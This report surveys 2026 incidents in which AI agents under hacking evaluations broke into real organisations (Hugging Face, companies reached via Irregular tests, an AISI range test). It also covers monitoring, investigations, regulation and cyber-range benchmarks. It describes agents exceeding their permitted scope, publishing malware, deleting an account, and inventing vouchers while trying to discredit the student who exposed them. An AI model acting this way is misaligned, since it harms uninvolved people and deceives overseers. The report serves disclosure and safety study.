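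OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on some of the July records. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may somewhat overstate what the system could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with hindsight.

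On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and had traced it to the right test, but the test continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

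## Other breaches of real systems during model testing

OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. By late September, AISI, Meta and Google had also disclosed cases, and OpenAI had reported another. Almost none of these models had to break out of a sandbox, because their test environments were already connected to the internet.

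### The incidents Anthropic found

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The six runs involved three Claude models, and all were capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers and helps run them. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

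The search missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious. Its fuller assessment, published on 9 September, covers four incidents, seven runs and four models. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with a single copy of Claude doing all the work.

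In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to that of the exercise's fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent most of its time failing to find the flag on the practice machine, then searched more widely and found the company's web application. Across the four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the worst run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's account. The model wrote that the site was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

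Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these companies leaked its credentials, which Claude used to get into the company's live database.

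Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It did not revise this conclusion when the security companies' scanners installed the package, and it was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target, a practice machine, shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine online, ran many checks on whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of it. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, got into one company's systems and downloaded files. Eventually it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

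In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. The model then got into an outside machine, gained administrator control and read one person's private information. It treated the machine as part of the exercise and continued until it had used up its budget.

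In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the first three models had stopped by itself, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. Its later experiments weaken that idea. Anthropic reran the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so it may have stopped when it did by chance.

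### AISI's test with the internet switched on

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, deliberately leaving the agents connected to the internet. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which outsiders can propose changes to. The agent apparently treated the project as connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). It proposed a change containing the code, then invented people to vouch for it. It also sent harmful messages and files to real people.

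Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports. The agent tried to discredit Demir and hide what it had done, but the maintainer refused the code.

AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though some had small effects. According to the same diagram, one suspicious user opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that compares the summer's incidents, credits the maintainer and this user with preventing harm. AISI also writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. The deception did not help the agents with their task. According to a reader's summary of the technical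 report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), no Mythos 5 run with out-of-scope actions captured the flag.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were less serious and happened in a single run. OpenAI reports that the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, and opened accounts with outside services. It also set up a server on the public internet that held attack code meant for the practice network. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

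AISI's instructions contributed to the problem. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had thought models with safety training would not need this guidance.

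Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* takes the word ‘unprompted’ from AISI. The word is accurate in that nobody told the agents to deceive or attack outsiders. But AISI had told them to break into something, and AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

### The other cases at Irregular

After Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, the same fault was found to have affected tests for three other developers. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model exploited a basic vulnerability, found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

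The next day, Meta confirmed a similar case, in which its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* relays a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the company's internal environment. An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. Without one, it is hard to know what the model took its target to be, or whether it would have stopped.

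Google's cases happened earlier than the others but became public last. In May, Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two, Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), did not think they required public disclosure. It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

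Google's reason was that Gemini had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). If these accounts are right, Gemini behaved better than any of the Claude models, since it stopped in all three cases. But it had already broken in each time, and the public has only Google's account of how quickly it stopped. The Claude research model also appeared to behave well until Anthropic reran it.

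It is unclear how accidental the open connection was. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. But a source told Sabin that such tests typically had it, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This would fit the "misunderstanding" that Anthropic described in July. Either way, the incidents at Irregular are better evidence about the models than about how often developers leave test environments open. Models from four developers attacked real organisations when they had the chance, but the incidents share a supplier and a fault, so they are not independent examples of open test environments.

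### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI's figures suggest that going out of bounds is fairly common, while Anthropic's suggest that it almost never happens:

| Test | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | Any action outside the scope of the test |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | The same |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | The same |
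| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |

The rate for Mythos 5 at AISI is about 4,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Part of the gap arises because AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, whereas Anthropic counted only successful intrusions (last column). By Anthropic's standard, AISI's rate might be close to zero, because the agents' main attempts failed.

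The runs also differ. All of AISI's agents had internet access and worked on the same difficult challenge. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many tests in which Claude could have obtained access but did not necessarily have it. In most of them, Claude may have had no open connection, or no reason to look beyond a target it could reach and solve. A fairer rate would include only runs in which Claude had both an open connection and a task it could not finish as intended. Six incidents would be a rate of 1% if there were 600 such runs, or 10% if there were 60. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the number of such runs.

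Anthropic's update shows how much the incident rate depends on the total searched. In September it had found seven runs with incidents, up from six in July, but it had searched 481 million records. Although Claude had not become safer, the rate was about one in 69 million, compared with one in 23,501 in July. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, likewise does not estimate from them how often such incidents happen.

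The two models at AISI are easier to compare because they took part in the same exercise. If both had been equally likely to go out of bounds, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents influenced others. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Sol's only out-of-bounds run also involved a token left by another agent. Mythos 5 was probably more likely than Sol to go out of bounds in this test, but the figures can't show by how much.

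Anthropic later compared several of its models in a simulated challenge that could only be solved by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rates for seven other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. These rates can be compared with each other, but they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the software that ran the simulation was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake.

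### Who noticed, and what the cases show about skill

| Case | How the models got internet access | Techniques | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Forced, through a zero-day | Novel and basic | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Accidental | Mostly basic, such as weak passwords | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Accidental | Basic | Irregular |
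| Meta's Muse Spark | Accidental | A vulnerability in an outside service; not sophisticated, according to Irregular | Apparently Irregular |
| Google's Gemini | Accidental | Basic: guessed passwords and exposed credentials | Apparently Irregular, about two months later |
| AISI | Deliberate | Fake identities and malicious code | AISI's security monitoring, and a student |

Most of these discoveries seem to go back to Hugging Face detecting an intruder in its own systems. That detection led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review, which alerted Irregular. Without it, the cases at Irregular might have stayed unknown for much longer. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

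Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not watched such tests in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely confirms this. It acknowledges that the company's security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and that for most tests the company had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. AISI also had no monitoring designed for its test, but its general security system triggered an alert, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

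Hundreds of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, carried out the Hugging Face breach. At Irregular, single agents found a real organisation, broke in and sometimes took data without a person choosing any step (full-chain operation). Some of these agents were copies of models available to customers, but ran with the usual safeguards off.

The victims were poorly protected, at least at the point of entry. The research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and got into one company. This is good evidence that an agent working alone can find a weak organisation somewhere on the internet, but much weaker evidence that it could get into a company chosen in advance. The models that attacked a real organisation with the same name as a fictional target came closer to breaking into a chosen target, but the reviews were meant to find break-ins, so failed attempts may be missing from the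 record.

### Later cases outside hacking tests

By October, Willison's running list of such incidents had grown to include incidents involving models that were not taking a hacking test. Three researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Agents working on an online research exercise had also spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and found edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

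In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring after a breach involving Medicare, so that staff could stop training if models used the internet in ways they were not supposed to. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had been active on outside websites. The New York Times reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department did not process any of them.

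Anthropic's claim in September to have found nothing else as serious as the four incidents can still be true, because filling in a form is not an intrusion. But the later cases show that testers' instructions to hack are not the only cause of the problem, since agents doing ordinary research also used outside systems in ways that nobody had approved.

### Whether the models should have stopped

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault, not the model's behaviour. There was a good case for this, because Claude had been told to attack a target, with no limits on where to look, and had been told falsely that it was offline. Practice networks also often contain realistic details, so finding a realistic company was not clear proof that something had gone wrong.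 Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, said in Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended.

By the end of August Anthropic was describing the incidents as failures of both security and alignment. In September it wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks that biased reasoning led the models to explain away signs that a target was real, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

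The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. It dropped the original plan in every rerun only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

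Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do. It already believed its target was real, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't explain its actions. In reruns, it interacted with the real site about 69% of the time, and further proof that the company existed made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of those interactions involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear rules would therefore probably have prevented the attack, which supports the operational view. Still, a human tester who found real customers' accounts would be expected to ask before deleting one.

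The operational view fits the early version of Opus 4.6 better, because that model tried to quit and could not. It also partly fits the research model. When Anthropic reran the task and gave that model a way to end it without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because the model also took nearly all the out-of-scope actions at AISI, where the set-up and the mistakes in it were different. Anthropic has found a possible reason in the model's training. It trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second, partly because its staff found it more usable, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale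 of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test environment was mainly at fault.

The open connection let Claude reach real companies in all four incidents, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 took so little notice of the signs that they were real. Anthropic's original judgement was reasonable for one or two of the incidents and wrong for the most serious one.

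Anthropic also tested its July claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It ran its cyber classifiers on the records of the first three incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each. A single flag is enough to end a session, so this supports the claim, although classifiers this sensitive would also block legitimate hacking tests. Another of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

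Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default, check that each task can be solved, and watch the runs as they happen. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim turned out to be false, and it gave Claude a reason to treat everything it found online as fake. An instruction would still have applied after Claude found it had internet access.

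## Who checks the companies' accounts, and what must be reported

Most of what the public knows about these breaches comes from the company whose model was involved. That company holds the full record of what the model did, and it decides when to search it and what to publish. However, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, three researchers reported the attack on RubyGems, and Google confirmed its three cases only after a newspaper asked about them. The FBI and several security companies have also described attacks by people who misused models. But victims and investigators can rarely tell how much a model did without human direction, so the developer is often the only source for that information.

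### Reasons to disclose and reasons to keep quiet

A break-in by an AI model is embarrassing for the company that developed it, but it also proves that the model is capable. Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* mocked OpenAI for seeming both apologetic and proud.

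Disclosure can also help a company sell security features. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes both Anthropic's response to its incidents and a new offering for business customers, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data. A company that reports its own failures may look more responsible than its rivals, which helps it when lawmakers are writing rules.

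However, publishing a detailed account of a breach can increase a company's legal risk by giving officials more to quote. When 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, they repeatedly quoted the company's blog post about the breach, and Alabama later cited the same post in a subpoena.

The evidence suggests that the companies did not make up or inflate the testing breaches. Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's, and AISI, a government body with no model to sell, saw GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 act outside the scope of its own test. It is harder to rule out that companies disclose breaches when it suits them. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and found the address of an OpenAI server. Google, which did have a choice, stayed silent for about seven weeks.

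Anthropic also chose to disclose. It could probably have kept the break-ins quiet, because the two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed them. Publishing suggests candour, although a company that wanted publicity would have published too. The timing is better evidence, and it looks more like neglect than a bid for publicity. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, although one of the break-ins it eventually found dated from January. If it had been looking for a dramatic story about its models, it had one in its files for months.

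Companies can also fail to report incidents because they did not search for them thoroughly. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly in July, so it left the search to AI agents, which missed the January break-in. The break-in came to light only because the company was collecting records for METR's outside review, which had not yet started.

### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

METR began gathering reports of such behaviour before the July breach. Its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information.

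After OpenAI's admission, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an investigation needs. What METR and Redwood Research got at OpenAI, according to Wijk and colleagues, was a good deal less:

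| What METR recommends | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 agents' records and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
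| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days, but it invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth of it to analyse the records.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from that week. Either way, the investigation left out the warnings in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, both of which bear on how well the company supervised its agents. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. They ruled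 out questions about OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited the investigators to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

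Critics objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One compared the investigation unfavourably with those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that companies should be legally required to let investigators in after serious incidents.

The investigators defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent" and point out that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. They also checked whether the data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

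That check is good evidence that OpenAI did not hand over a flattering selection, at least for that week. The investigators also published a conclusion about the agents' motive that differs from OpenAI's. The investigation therefore seems to have been reasonably independent on its seven questions. The critics are right about its limits, because OpenAI's account of its safeguards and training has not been publicly checked in the same way. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but that is less useful to outsiders than a report they can read.

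A less obvious weakness is that METR depends on companies' goodwill for its next investigation. Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a crash investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether the report would affect future access.

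Both companies' incidents also produced more material than people could read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read theirs, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In its wider search, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. In both cases, people checked only a small part of the models' work.

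### METR's work at Anthropic

The terms Anthropic agreed for a review of its four incidents look more generous. The company described them on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR would have eight weeks at first, which could be extended. It could see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Eight weeks from that announcement would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

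METR does not appear to have published a review of AISI's test either. Anthropic first mentioned the planned review in August, right after describing its own incidents and AISI's, but the September agreement covers only the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The main account of AISI's test is therefore still AISI's own. According to Out-Law, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem.

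Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

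METR's review was light, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company's power to veto a review does not always make the review lenient, but readers would never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

In October Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems that employees have, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most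 informative. Closer access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for the public to check.

### Legal duties, official inquiries and promises

Governments have responded to the breaches of 2026 in several ways, and only some of them are binding:

| Measure | What it calls for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Binding, for models on the market |
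| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | Keeping records, protecting whistleblowers, stopping certain tests | A demand, not a court order |
| Alabama's subpoena | Documents and information from OpenAI | A legal order, which OpenAI could contest |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Legal orders |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

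Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. These companies must report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, so the reporting duty may cover their part in the incident, if it counts as serious. It would be strange for the rule to cover only those copies, because it would miss the models that developers understand least.

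Under the Act's timetable, the relevant EU duties already apply to newer general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* says the duties start in August 2027, but that is the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Reports under Article 55 go to officials, not to the public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

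In the United States, most official pressure has come through consumer-protection law. In the 3 August letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 states told OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records and to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing. They also told it to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could show that it could do so safely. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep evidence, but the letter alone cannot force OpenAI to stop the tests.

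Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. The Next Web counts 16 requests, with answers due on 14 September. Two cover every other time one of OpenAI's models broke into a system or used credentials on a public service, and the answers would be the most useful for checking the company's public account. Another request is for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. That could lead the state to useful witnesses, but it might also make employees wary of putting concerns in writing.

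None of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers, so OpenAI could argue for narrowing them. OpenAI said publicly that it would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings. It published the report on 26 August.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

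Subpoenas can obtain records that a company would never volunteer, but they cover only past events, and the answers may stay confidential. Congress has so far relied on hearings. On 30 September, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. But much of what METR knows comes from access that companies chose to give it.

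The White House has relied on a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. On 3 December it said that, to carry out the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will pay the auditors they hire, whereas METR refuses payment for this kind of work. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

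## Test results in practice challenges and simulated networks

Controlled tests depend less on what a company chooses to disclose than incident reports do, because an outside body can run them and publish the failures along with the successes. AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, although it still needs developers to supply unreleased models and versions without cyber classifiers.

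On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed.

### The hardest range

The network is a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody intentionally planted a way into this one, so a model had to find a route the designers had missed.

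The agents started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

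The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long.

AISI saw the agents form hypotheses about the protected systems, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

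A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. The result is good evidence that they could get through the inner defences, but it is unclear how often they would have succeeded if the router had been configured correctly.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's risk framework. A model at this level can, roughly, attack well-protected systems in new ways without human help. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

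GPT-5.6 Sol can do harm despite its failures on Zero Energy. Copies of it took part in the breach of Hugging Face in July, alongside hundreds of copies of a research model.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of OpenAI model on different tests. Irregular, which ran several of the tests that led to breaches of real companies, worked with OpenAI on the comparison. In its multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to a perfect score on Zero Energy. The apparent improvement depends a good deal on whether a test's difficulty falls between the abilities of the old and new models.

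On Irregular's short tasks, the two models scored 94% and 100% in simulated network attacks. They scored 51% and 52% on evasion tasks, so the newer model was apparently no better at avoiding detection.

AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for Anthropic's or Google's latest models, though it expects to test other developers' models (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The results for OpenAI's models therefore do not show that they are better at hacking than Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

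Anthropic's published results for its own recent models are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. Anthropic upgraded the model again in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. A test of the released version of Fable would therefore measure its safeguards as well as its hacking skill.

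### Short challenges, graded by experience

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, each of which covers a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need. Its full set has 96 challenges, but it uses 70 of them to compare models over time:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Challenges |
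|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginner-level tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert level 73% of the time. If the full set has a similar share of expert challenges, that score comes from a small number of tasks, and one or two could change it noticeably. But one or two tasks can't explain a rise from no successes to 73% in about a year.

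These challenges are becoming less useful for ranking the best models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the US research organisation RAND, suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation, where leading models solve nearly everything and their scores no longer differ. A high score also does not show whether a model can combine the skills that the challenges test separately.

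### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built cyber ranges to test that combination. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take over all of it, with no defenders. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems.

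Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which did better on both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
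|---|---|---|
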